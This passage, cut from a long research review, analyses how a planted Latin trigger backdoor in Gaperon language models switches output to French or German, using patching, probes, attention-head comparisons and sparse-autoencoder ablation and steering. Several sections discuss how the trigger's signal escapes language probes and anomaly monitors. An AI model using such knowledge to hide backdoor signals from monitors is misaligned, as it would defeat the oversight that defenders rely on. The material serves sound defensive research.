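The Gaperon-8B results therefore establish only that these particular probes miss a signal on which the output depends. A monitor that used similar probes to scan the middle layers for signs of an unexpected language would not have caught this backdoor.

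### Is the signal orthogonal to French?

Kulumba and colleagues go further and claim that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for language, so moving within that subspace changes nothing along the language direction. If they are right, even a perfect detector for the natural French direction would miss the signal.

To define that direction at layer $\ell$, they took the same 30 sentence pairs and subtracted the English vector from the French one at the last token of each pair. They averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1:

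$$\bar d_\ell = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\Big(r^{(i)}_{\text{French}} - r^{(i)}_{\text{English}}\Big), \qquad d_{\text{nat},\ell} = \frac{\bar d_\ell}{\lVert \bar d_\ell \rVert}$$

The product $r\cdot d_{\text{nat},\ell}$ then measures how far a residual-stream vector $r$ points towards French.

This works only if the 30 differences point roughly the same way. Kulumba and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every two of them and averaged the results. An average near 0 means that the differences between French and English don't share a direction. The average was highest at layer 1, fell through the middle layers, recovered partly at layers 22 to 25 and fell again at layer 31. The researchers report that the direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, and in an appendix they call it geometrically meaningful only in layers 0 to 5.

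The orthogonality claim therefore has little support in the layers it is about. The average of 30 unrelated vectors is short, but scaling it to length 1 hides this and leaves an arbitrary direction. In a space this large, almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to an arbitrary one. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in magnitude. Real activations aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but one would expect a value close to zero even if the trigger's signal were closely related to French.

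The same doubt applies less strongly to the last layer, layer 31. The triggered vectors there point along the estimated French direction, which is the basis for saying that the signal finally joins ordinary French. The direction is unstable at this layer too, but strong alignment with it is less likely to occur by chance than weak alignment.

The middle layers may still contain a stable language direction. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 European Parliament sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and computed the average vector for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) reports that a small set of dimensions, the same across layers,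 controls the change from English-like states to words of the target language. These dimensions can be found with as few as 50 sentences, and changing them switched a model's output language while largely preserving the meaning.

The models are different, so Gaperon-8B may represent languages differently, but the difference in methods could also explain the contrast. Martins and Dunn average over all the tokens of a sentence, which should cancel much of the variation between individual words. The vector at a single last token mixes the language with whatever the model is about to write next, and 30 pairs may be too few to average that out. The dimensions in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* would make a fairer comparison, because they control the output language rather than only reflecting the input. If the trigger's signal lay outside such dimensions in Gaperon-8B, the claim of orthogonality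 would be much more convincing.

### The last MLP turns the signal into French

The MLP in layer 31, at the very end of the model, makes the largest single contribution. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only its output, the model recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect. That would lift the median score well above zero, so this one MLP layer is enough to make the model prefer French even though the trigger's positions still contain noise.

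The 62% measures how much of the final preference for French enters the residual stream at the last MLP. The researchers copied that MLP's output from a clean run, and as Heimersheim and Nanda point out about such patches, the output already reflects what the earlier layers did, so the 62% can't be credited to the last MLP alone.

The percentages for different parts don't add up to a whole because they can overlap. An early head influences the output mainly by changing what later layers receive, so its share may include some of what the last MLP writes. Adding the early heads' 20% to 25% to the MLP's 62% could count part of the effect twice.

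Antoun and colleagues found further signs that the trigger's signal has become an ordinary signal for French by the end of the model. They used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at several layers into features. After the last MLP, the feature that best matched the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from those prompts. It mostly promoted common French function words, so it reflects the choice of French, whether or not a trigger caused that choice.

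Ordinary multilingual models also turn towards the output language late in their computation. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) broke these models' computations into features and found language-specific ones mainly in the early and late layers. The last phase of a trigger's path may therefore look much the same as when a model writes French without a trigger. If so, a defender can't identify the backdoor from that phase alone.

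### Is the middle of the network only transport?

Layer 17 is an exception to the simple picture of the middle layers, in which the residual stream carries the signal and no other part adds much. Restoring layer 17's attention output recovered about 22% of the effect on average, and zeroing the trigger's keys and values showed that layers 0 and 17 were the two critical places. Blocking only the late layers changed nothing, but the signal weakened as the researchers extended the block back towards layer 17.

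The 22% varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Kulumba and colleagues treat it as a secondary contribution and suggest that it may come from a subset of prompts on which particular heads respond strongly. Lasnier and colleagues offer some independent support for taking it seriously. They found that head 26 of layer 17 and head 17 of layer 27 were among the heads with the largest effects for both the French and the German trigger. Head 17 of layer 27 also responds to ordinary French text.

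The strongest heads that Lasnier and colleagues found were mostly in the upper third of the network, which seems to contradict the importance of layers 3 to 7. The two results are compatible if many early heads each have a small effect and a few late heads each have a noticeable one. A ranking of single heads would then put the late ones first, even if the early heads together matter more. The methods also differ, because Lasnier and colleagues inserted each head's average output over many triggered prompts. Averaging would weaken the effect of an early head whose output depends on the surrounding text.

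Layer 17's role is less clear. Its heads might attend to the trigger's earlier tokens again and collect more information, which would mean the gathering continues after layer 7, or they might only process what is already in the last position. The zeroing experiment can't easily separate these possibilities because the trigger's ninth token is the last position. If the researchers zeroed that token's keys and values too, the heads lost access to their own position as well as to the eight earlier tokens.

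### How much of a bottleneck is the last position?

Kulumba and colleagues describe the whole path as a serial bottleneck, meaning that the signal has to pass through the last position. They tested this by running the model with the trigger intact and replacing the vector at the last position with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. Mitigation was about 95% with common words and over 100% with noise at every layer.

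A mitigation of more than 100% means the output ends up further from French than when the whole trigger is corrupted. At 108%, the median score would be about −1.4 instead of −0.9. The researchers attribute this to the noise, which puts the vector in a state that suppresses French more than removing the trigger does. The 95% figure is more believable.

The architecture and the trigger's placement guarantee part of this result, at both ends of the network. Because the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, corrupting the last position at layer 0 destroys the trigger's ninth token before any attention head has read it. After the final layer, the model computes the next word from the last position's vector alone, so corrupting that vector must corrupt the prediction.

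The layers in between are more informative. If the last position is corrupted at layer 10, for example, the other eight trigger positions still hold clean information, and heads in the remaining 21 layers could use it to rebuild the signal, but they evidently don't. Those heads may no longer read the trigger at that depth, or the corrupted vector may prevent them from reading it, since a head at the last position uses that position's vector to determine where to attend. Either way there is no backup route, but only the first explanation would mean that the other positions have become irrelevant.

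A further test corrupted trigger positions from layer 28 onwards. Corrupting any one of the first eight, or all eight together, had little effect, but corrupting the ninth as well stopped the backdoor completely. By layer 28, then, the signal is clearly in the ninth position. Because layer 28 comes well after layer 17, the test doesn't show whether heads at layer 17 had attended again to the earlier tokens. Corrupting the first eight positions from layer 8 onwards, while leaving the ninth intact, would answer that question.

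The best evidence for an early bottleneck comes from restoring the last trigger position. Recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 while the other eight trigger positions still held noise. So from early on, a single vector contains much of what the model needs to switch to French, although the architecture doesn't require this.

The trigger's position limits how far this result generalizes. In the training samples that Lasnier and colleagues reproduce, the trigger comes right before the first French word, and both studies tested it there. The model therefore never had to move the signal beyond the trigger's last token. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger could be at the start of a request, and the signal then had to cross the rest of the text. This requires attention heads to copy the signal at least once more, perhaps in later layers.

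The tests also measure only the next token. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make it likely to continue in French, and the trigger's signal may no longer be necessary. A backdoor that has to influence a long answer less obviously can't rely on this effect.

The bottleneck is also of limited use for defence, because the vector at the last position contains the trigger's signal along with everything else the model uses to choose the next word. Corrupting this vector stops the backdoor, but either kind of corruption can also turn the output into nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues saw this when they read a sample of outputs, but they didn't measure how much ordinary French the model loses. They leave open whether the trigger's direction can be separated from the natural French one.

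### How far the path has been checked

All the evidence for the complete path comes from one trigger in one model. Lasnier and colleagues also found the early gathering in two more model sizes and with the German trigger, but nobody has repeated the measurements of the middle layers and the last MLP at those sizes. Kulumba and colleagues expect the important layers to shift in a larger or smaller network, even if the order of events stays the same.

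The German trigger can't serve as a second case because the researchers couldn't trace it reliably. They estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training text. Their method relies on probes for German and on the scores of typical German words, and both may fail if the model learned German poorly.

Apertus hasn't provided a convincing replication so far either. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, perhaps because the training data contained so few poisoned conversations. A replication would need another model with a trigger that works on nearly every prompt and a target language that the model writes well.

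## Does a trigger build its own circuit or take over an existing one?

Training could build separate components for a backdoor, which a defender might hope to find and delete. Or the trigger could activate components the model already uses, such as those that make it write French after a French prompt. Lasnier and colleagues argue that Gaperon's triggers activate existing components, which they call hijacking. Their evidence is fairly good for the late layers, where the model chooses its output language, but much weaker for the early layers, where it recognises the trigger.

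### Comparing trigger heads with language heads

In the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that respond to the trigger and those that respond to ordinary French or German, then counted how many heads were in both sets.

The data came from 1,000 English web passages published after the models' training cutoff. Each passage was split into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and another language model translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

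To find the trigger heads, they put one of their ten fake Latin triggers after an English opening. They then replaced one head's output with $\bar a$, its average output after the real trigger, and measured the effect on $y$, the first token of the French or German continuation:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde x,\ a \leftarrow \bar a) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the input with the fake trigger and $a$ is the head's usual output on it.

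The search for language heads used no trigger. Here $\tilde x$ was an English opening, and $\bar a$ was the head's average output after openings in the target language. A head with a large $\Delta$ therefore carries the information that the text should continue in the target language, such as French.

Lasnier and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each search, because at most ten stood out. They compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads on either. If the lists share $s$ heads, this is

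$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}$$

If the two lists share three heads, they contain 17 different heads in total, so the index is 3/17, or 0.18. Five shared heads give 5/15, or 0.33, and six give 6/14, or 0.43. An index of 0.43 therefore means that more than half of the heads in each list are shared, even though the number looks low.

In Gaperon-8B, the overlap index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Across all three model sizes it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. For French in the 8B model, the overlap was clearest for head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30.

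### Could the overlap be chance?

Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from the 1,024 in Gaperon-8B would share about 0.1 heads on average, with an expected Jaccard index below 0.01. They would share three or more heads less than once in 10,000 tries.

Random lists are a weak baseline, though, because the high-scoring heads are mostly in the upper layers. Drawing both lists at random from only the top third of the 8B model raises the average overlap to about 0.3 heads. That is still far below five or six, so depth alone doesn't explain the result.

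A stricter test would compare the trigger heads with the top heads for an unrelated task, because some late heads may affect many kinds of predictions and would then rank highly for any task. Lasnier and colleagues don't report this comparison.

To check whether planting the triggers had created the language heads, they also searched for heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon. They found many of the same heads. In the 8B model, any two of the four languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads. These heads seem to encode the output language in general, which also explains why the French trigger's heads overlap with the heads for ordinary German.

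The French and German triggers also share heads with each other, three of ten in the smallest model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B. Antoun and colleagues found a similar trend with sparse autoencoders. In the 8B model, they found features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare, but in the 1B model they found none in 10 layers. Larger models may handle different triggers more uniformly, but both results come from the same model family.

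### Do the shared heads write the same thing?

Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether a head that takes part in both processes produces similar output in each. For the most strongly shared head in each model, they compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Similarities between French and German outputs were closer to zero, so the head doesn't produce the same vector on every input.

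For French in the 8B model, the cosine is only 0.37. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 14% at 0.37, compared with 64% at 0.80. So most of what this head writes after the French trigger differs from what it writes after ordinary French. The comparison also covers only one head per model.

### Removing the shared heads

If a trigger depends on the shared heads, removing them should make the target-language continuation harder for the model to predict. Lasnier and colleagues found this for German, where removing the shared heads raised perplexity by roughly 0.2 to 50 points more than removing the same number of random heads, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. The effect was much larger in the 1B and 24B models than in the 8B model, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

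For French, removing the shared heads had a noticeable effect only in the 1B model. It had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models, which is evidence against the idea that the French trigger works through these heads.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest, more plausibly than in their other explanation, that the model has several redundant ways to produce French and the others make up for the missing heads. This fits with the large contribution that Kulumba and colleagues measured for the last MLP layer. Lasnier and colleagues also suggest that French is a "default mode" for these models because they trained on so much of it. That can't be literally true, since Gaperon-8B continues an English prompt in English unless the trigger is there.

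Perplexity may also hide an effect, because it is averaged over the whole continuation, and after the first few French words the model can infer the language from the text itself. Removing the heads might stop the switch at the first word and still barely change the average. Counting how often the model still switches to French would be a better test, but Lasnier and colleagues don't report that count.

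The evidence for each trigger is still incomplete. Researchers have traced the French trigger through the 8B model, but removing the shared heads there doesn't affect it. Removing them does affect the German trigger, but Kulumba and colleagues couldn't trace it.

### How can the signal be hidden from language probes?

The finding that the trigger shares heads with ordinary language processing seems to conflict with another result from Gaperon-8B. Kulumba and colleagues found that their language probes classify triggered text as English through much of the network. If the trigger uses the model's ordinary language heads, one might expect the probes to detect its effect.

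But these findings concern different layers and different measurements:

| Finding in Gaperon-8B | Layers | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger's information gathers at its last token | Roughly 2 to 7 | How much restoring the residual stream brings back the switch |
| Language probes miss the signal | 17 to 26 | Whether the whole residual stream resembles that of ordinary French sentences |
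| The French trigger and ordinary French share heads | Most clearly 27 and 30 | How much one head's average output raises the probability of the first French token |
| The last MLP pushes the output towards French | 31 | How much restoring that layer's output brings back the switch |

The most clearly shared heads are just after the layers where the probes fail. The trigger's signal could therefore travel through the middle layers in its own form until late heads, and then the last MLP, turn it into an ordinary signal for French. A head can also write something French-like while the probe still outputs "English", because the probe reads the whole residual stream and the head adds only one term to that sum.

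This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested the handover directly. A researcher could do so by using path patching to restore the trigger's signal only in the input to the shared heads, then checking whether those heads write their usual French output.

The conflict is also weaker because the natural French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The probes' failure in those layers therefore doesn't prove that the signal is unrelated to French.

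### Which parts of the backdoor are new?

Training on the poisoned samples must add something new to the model, because a model that never saw them would not have learned to connect these three Latin words with French. Lasnier and colleagues find that the trigger's representation forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, depending on the model and the trigger, but the clearest shared heads in the 8B model are more than 80% of the way through. Their evidence is mostly about the late part of the path, so it does not fully support their conclusion that triggers "do not form new circuits."

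Even among the top ten heads, four to seven aren't shared. Some of these may rank just below tenth on the other list, and others may be specific to the trigger.

Some of the features Antoun and colleagues found respond to both triggers but rarely to ordinary translation requests. These features aren't simply part of the model's system for writing French, which suggests that the model has some circuitry specific to the triggers. However, the comparison texts didn't include fake Latin triggers, so some of these features may respond to any odd Latin phrase.

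"Hijacking" also suggests that the language heads came first and the trigger took them over later. In Gaperon, the poisoned samples were spread through pretraining, so the heads may have developed both functions at the same time. Repeating the search on checkpoints saved during training could show the order in which the functions developed.

When a backdoor is added by fine-tuning, the model already has circuits from its earlier training, and there is some reason to expect the trigger to reuse them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) compared a language model with a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, which had become much better at tracking which object has which property. Both versions used the same circuit, and the fine-tuned one did better mainly because one step in that circuit had improved. This is limited evidence about triggers, because the original model could already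 do the tracking task to some extent, whereas recognising a trigger is a new task.

### The case for a separate circuit

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may use a "somewhat segregated computation pathway". They base this on the double-triangle attention pattern in their backdoored Llama model. This pattern shows which tokens exchange information, but not whether the heads involved are also used for other tasks. The same head could process the trigger's tokens at one position and ordinary words at another, so the trigger may have either built its own circuit or taken over an existing one.

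A backdoor can be planted in a separate component if the model has one. *BadEngram* describes a model with 14.2 million parameters and four layers, each with an added memory module. The model chooses one of five tools. Copying the outputs of the attacked memory modules into a clean version of the model gave an attack success rate of 96.6%, the same as in the attacked model.

But this experiment also supports part of the hijacking account. The rest of the clean model had never learned the backdoor, but it still turned the memory's output into the wrong choice of tool. So a backdoor can use an entirely separate part to recognise the trigger and still rely on the model's ordinary components to produce the behaviour.

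### Evidence from other model families

No one seems to have repeated the head comparison outside Gaperon. The closest independent evidence comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026). *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* examined whether different backdoors share features with each other in models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, not whether a backdoor shares parts with normal behaviour.

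They ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. They tested three backdoors: one that makes the model answer harmful requests, one that makes it print a fixed threat, and one that locks the model unless the prompt contains a password. For each backdoor, they listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

Some of these features also affected backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find them. When one feature was suppressed, a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests stopped working entirely, and the success of another, which makes the model give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, fell by 81%.

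Strengthening a different feature made the model produce the target behaviour of a sentiment backdoor on 89% of clean prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction built from general questions such as "Are you a malicious model?" did the same on 100% of clean prompts. Pushing the model in any of many directions may be enough to flip a sentiment label.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the backdoors built new circuits or took over existing ones. Mahmoud and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders, which can describe a backdoor only in terms of the features in their fixed dictionary. A new direction created by the poisoning could have gone unnoticed or appeared as a mixture of old ones. The study also compared clean models with poisoned ones, so some of the shared changes could come from fine-tuning in general.

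However, suppressing the best shared feature lowered the attack success rate by only 42% for a sentiment backdoor inserted by editing weights directly. The five features also failed to control a backdoor in which the model had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, did control it.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat the 2027 backdoor as a case where their shared mechanism fails. The backdoor arguably supports the hijacking account, though, because it works through features for its own subject, much as Gaperon's trigger works through heads for its target language.

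They also suspect that refusal backdoors reuse the model's normal refusal circuitry, because these backdoors were harder to prevent by suppressing the shared features during training. A more direct test would check whether the same features are active when a clean model refuses a harmful request. Jailbreak backdoors may also reuse normal processing, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger makes harmful prompts look like harmless ones inside Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

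### What shared parts mean for defence

If a trigger works through ordinary language heads, a monitor that checks those heads for unusual activity may miss it. Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot of defences that search for out-of-distribution activations, which are activations unlike those on normal inputs.

This is a reasonable worry for the late layers, but they didn't test such a monitor on Gaperon. A trigger can also reuse existing parts and still leave unusual traces. A probe doesn't classify the signal in the middle layers as ordinary French, and an anomaly detector may not classify it as ordinary English either. In other backdoored models, Jin and colleagues found that triggered inputs made many attention heads abnormally similar.

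Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. A monitor could raise an alarm when the French heads become active in a conversation where nobody has used or asked for French. This adds little for a language switch, since the French output is easy to see. Monitoring would be more useful for behaviours that are harder to spot in the text, if researchers know which heads control them.

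Removing the shared parts is riskier than monitoring them. In Gaperon, removing the shared heads made the model worse at ordinary German as well as at German after the trigger. In the 8B and 24B models, it had almost no effect on French, with or without the trigger. Removal therefore did not disable the trigger while leaving the ordinary ability intact in either language.

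## Do the parts that recognise a trigger also control the behaviour?

The parts of a model that recognise a trigger often don't control the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues found directions in Gaperon-8B's activations that respond to the trigger and to almost nothing else, yet the model still switched languages after many of them were removed. A few other directions did control the switch. A defender could use the directions that only recognise the trigger to detect triggered inputs, but would have to find the ones that control the switch to disable the backdoor.

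Whole attention heads and MLP layers are too coarse to answer this question, because the same head can process both the trigger and ordinary French, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Antoun and colleagues therefore split the activations into smaller pieces.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one property of the text, such as being in French or containing the trigger.

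Antoun and colleagues mostly used a type of SAE that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*. Given an activation $x$, its encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

JumpReLU sets every value below that feature's threshold $\theta_j$ to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so most features are inactive on any one token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

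$$\hat x = b_{dec} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $b_{dec}$ is a constant vector. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features. Lowering the second usually raises the first, because a sum of fewer features makes a worse copy.

In Gaperon-8B, $x$ has 4,096 entries for the residual stream, and the dictionaries contained 32,768 or 131,072 features.

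To ablate a set of features $S$, a researcher replaces the activation with a reconstruction that leaves them out:

$$\hat x_{\setminus S} = b_{dec} + \sum_{j\notin S} f_j\, d_j$$

To steer with a feature, the researcher instead adds its direction to the original activation on an input without the trigger:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

The number $m_j$ is an estimate of how active the feature gets on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Ablation tests whether the backdoor depends on the features, and steering tests whether one feature is enough to produce the behaviour.

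When SAE features are ablated, the model loses both those features and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction, not with the original activation. Antoun and colleagues do the same, and treat an ablation as valid only if the model still switches language at least half the time under the full reconstruction.

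### Features that fire without affecting the answer

A feature can be active on a prompt and have no influence on the answer, even in a model without a backdoor. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, found with a close relative of the SAE, that both respond to the word "green" and promote it. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, both features were active. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned colour codes. When the question was about the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

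Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether the same features recognise an input and control the output in two Gemma 2 models. They gave several thousand features two scores each. The input score measures how well the words a feature promotes match the words that activate it. The output score measures how much the probability of the promoted words rises when the feature is strengthened. Few features scored high on both. High input scores typically appeared in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both.

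The output score would probably miss a feature that carries a trigger's signal through the middle layers, because the feature may not promote any particular word until a later layer acts on it. Finding such a feature requires testing the backdoor's behaviour.

### How Antoun and colleagues tested Gaperon

They trained SAEs on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models, using 4 billion tokens of the pretraining mixture. In one version of this data, about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, and in an enriched version about 1% did. They took activations from three sites: the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer.

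To find features that detect a trigger, they compared three kinds of input:

- 5,000 English prompts followed by the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests for a translation
- 100,000 samples of pretraining text without the trigger, about 100 million tokens in all

In triggered prompts, they looked only at the trigger's last token, where earlier work had found that the signal gathers. They looked at every token in the other two kinds of input.

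They scored each feature by F1, which combines two rates. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 of 1.0 means that the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else, which is a strict standard with so many control tokens. One feature had full recall and a precision of 0.998, so it must have fired on only about ten control tokens.

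The causal tests used up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE. One test ablated these features together on 100 triggered prompts, and the other steered with each feature separately on 100 clean prompts at four strengths. A language classifier then labelled up to 64 tokens of the model's output.

### Only the residual stream offered control

The clearest results come from SAEs trained on the enriched data at layer 15 of the 8B model, about halfway through the network. Each value in the table is the best that any SAE reached at that site, so values in the same row can come from different SAEs.

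| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Highest rate of target language under steering (%) | Largest valid fall under ablation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89 | 79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0 | 92 |

All three sites contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream have much effect on the behaviour. In the strongest French case, the model wrote French on 82% of triggered prompts after reconstruction and on 3% after ablation. The same SAE produced both this drop and the 89% rate under steering. For German, ablation lowered the rate from 92% to 0%.

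The ablated model returned to English on 89% of the French-trigger prompts and 97% of the German-trigger ones, so it wasn't just producing broken text. In the runs with the largest falls, removing only the most effective feature accounted for 67 of the 79 points for French and 90 of the 92 for German.

This ablation is the most precise intervention on Gaperon's triggers so far. Corrupting the whole vector at the last position also stops the switch, but can turn the output into nonsense. Antoun and colleagues don't report whether the ablated model can still write French when a user asks for it. It probably can, because the best detectors are almost never active on translation requests. But the ablation also removed lower-scoring features, which may be less specific.

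The contrast between the residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs is partly due to which layers Antoun and colleagues tested. For the 8B model, they trained attention and MLP SAEs only at layers 15 and 26. Kulumba and colleagues found that much of the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by layer 5. At layer 15, the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote, while the attention and MLP outputs are only that layer's additions. Removing a feature from one of these additions leaves the earlier signal in place. Attention features in layers 3 to 7, where the heads gather the trigger, might still control the switch.

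### How much depends on the choice of SAE?

The table shows the best values, but the method often failed. The French row comes from four residual-stream SAEs, one for each combination of two dictionary sizes and two sparsity settings. Their highest steering rates were 89%, 4%, 1% and 1%. With one of the sparsity settings, the reconstruction alone reduced the rate of switching to French to 0% at both dictionary sizes, and the rate of switching to German to 11% and 33%. This made four of the eight residual-stream ablations at this layer invalid.

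The output turned French on 89 of 100 clean prompts, which can't be luck, so a feature that induces French clearly exists. The 95% interval for that rate is 81% to 94%, but it covers only the uncertainty from sampling prompts and doesn't account for picking the best run. Figures from the best of several runs also don't show how likely another researcher would be to find the feature.

Even among the valid runs, the highest French steering rate fell from 89% to 4% when the dictionary had four times as many features and the same sparsity setting. Ablation still lowered the French rate by 61 points, but the model then wrote English on only 47% of prompts. One possible cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several related ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest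 statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and suggested that adding such split features would help.

The type of SAE made a similar difference. Antoun and colleagues also tried Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. These also detected the French trigger perfectly on the same data and layer, but ablating all the selected features together lowered the French rate by at most 6 points in the valid runs. For German, the largest drop was 90 points, almost the same as with the main SAE type. Someone who tried only Matryoshka SAEs would have concluded that no feature controls the French trigger.

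A more basic problem with SAEs is that a feature might detect the trigger perfectly without being a unit that the model itself uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which they fixed the features' directions at random, fixed their activation patterns at random, or kept the directions close to random ones. These SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's factual answers. The ablations are better evidence, though they would be more convincing if compared with ablations of randomly chosen residual-stream features that are equally active after the trigger.

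Nobody knows whether the results hold in a larger model. The SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained on Gaperon-24B didn't converge reliably.

### Why is it easier to suppress a backdoor than to induce it?

Antoun and colleagues also trained a residual-stream SAE at nearly every layer. With these SAEs, ablation worked at many early and middle layers of the 8B model, but steering was far less successful. Steering achieved a French rate of at most 54%, at layer 22, and a German rate of at most 1%. Similarly, in the 1B model, ablation lowered the French rate by at least 80 percentage points at layers 2 to 8, but steering produced French on at most 26% of clean prompts at any layer.

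This may be partly because the backdoor needs several features at once, like the attention heads that each carry a different piece of the trigger. Removing one feature would then stop the backdoor, even though adding one wouldn't be enough to start it.

A feature's effect can also depend on the surrounding text. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared how the output scores changed. Few features pushed the output in a consistent direction. The effects varied most for features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, because the right output then differs from prompt to prompt. A trigger feature's effect may vary in the same way if the feature means "switch language now" and later layers choose the word.

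The steering may also have been too weak for the features that best detect the trigger. The method scales steering strength by each feature's estimated maximum activation on clean prompts, where a near-perfect trigger detector is hardly ever active. Steering may therefore activate the feature much less than the trigger does. Scaling by the feature's activation on triggered prompts would be a fairer test of whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour.

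For German, Antoun and colleagues suggest that another cause is how little German the models saw in training. But their results count against this as the main explanation. A layer 15 feature from one SAE, which they trained without any trigger text, made the 8B model write German on 93% of clean prompts. The model therefore has a direction that reliably starts German, but the features selected for detecting the trigger didn't provide it.

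An SAE's training data can also affect steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on several languages steer a model's output language better than SAEs trained only on English. That difference can't explain the German result either, because the SAE with the successful German feature was trained on the same mixture with the triggers left out.

### Inducing the behaviour doesn't identify the backdoor

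Steering can also succeed with a feature that the trigger doesn't depend on. At layer 8 of the 1B model, steering with the best feature produced French on 98% of clean prompts, but the largest valid ablation at that layer lowered the triggered French rate by only 5 percentage points. A feature for ordinary French would give this result, because strengthening it makes the model write French whether or not the trigger acts through it.

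Such features exist in models with no known backdoor. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched the output of two Gemma 2 models from English to French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese in up to 90% of cases by changing a single feature. The 89% in Gaperon-8B therefore shows control over French, while the evidence that the trigger relies on features at layer 15 comes from the ablation.

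Mahmoud and colleagues found that strengthening one feature in Qwen3-8B could induce their sentiment backdoor on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it had no effect on that backdoor. With a backdoor that prints a fixed threat, suppressing the same feature stopped the backdoor completely, but strengthening it produced the threat on only 1% of clean prompts. Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the backdoor as well as the feature.

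### Last-layer features reflect a choice already made

The best French-trigger feature after Gaperon-8B's last MLP, which mostly reflects the choice of French, has an F1 of only 0.32. Ablating it together with the two other candidates at that layer didn't suppress the backdoor, and the French rate rose from 71% to 77%. Steering with any of the three produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts.

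A cheaper method would have pointed to these features as causes. Antoun and colleagues also computed each feature's attribution, which estimates from gradients how much removing it would change the model's preference for French:

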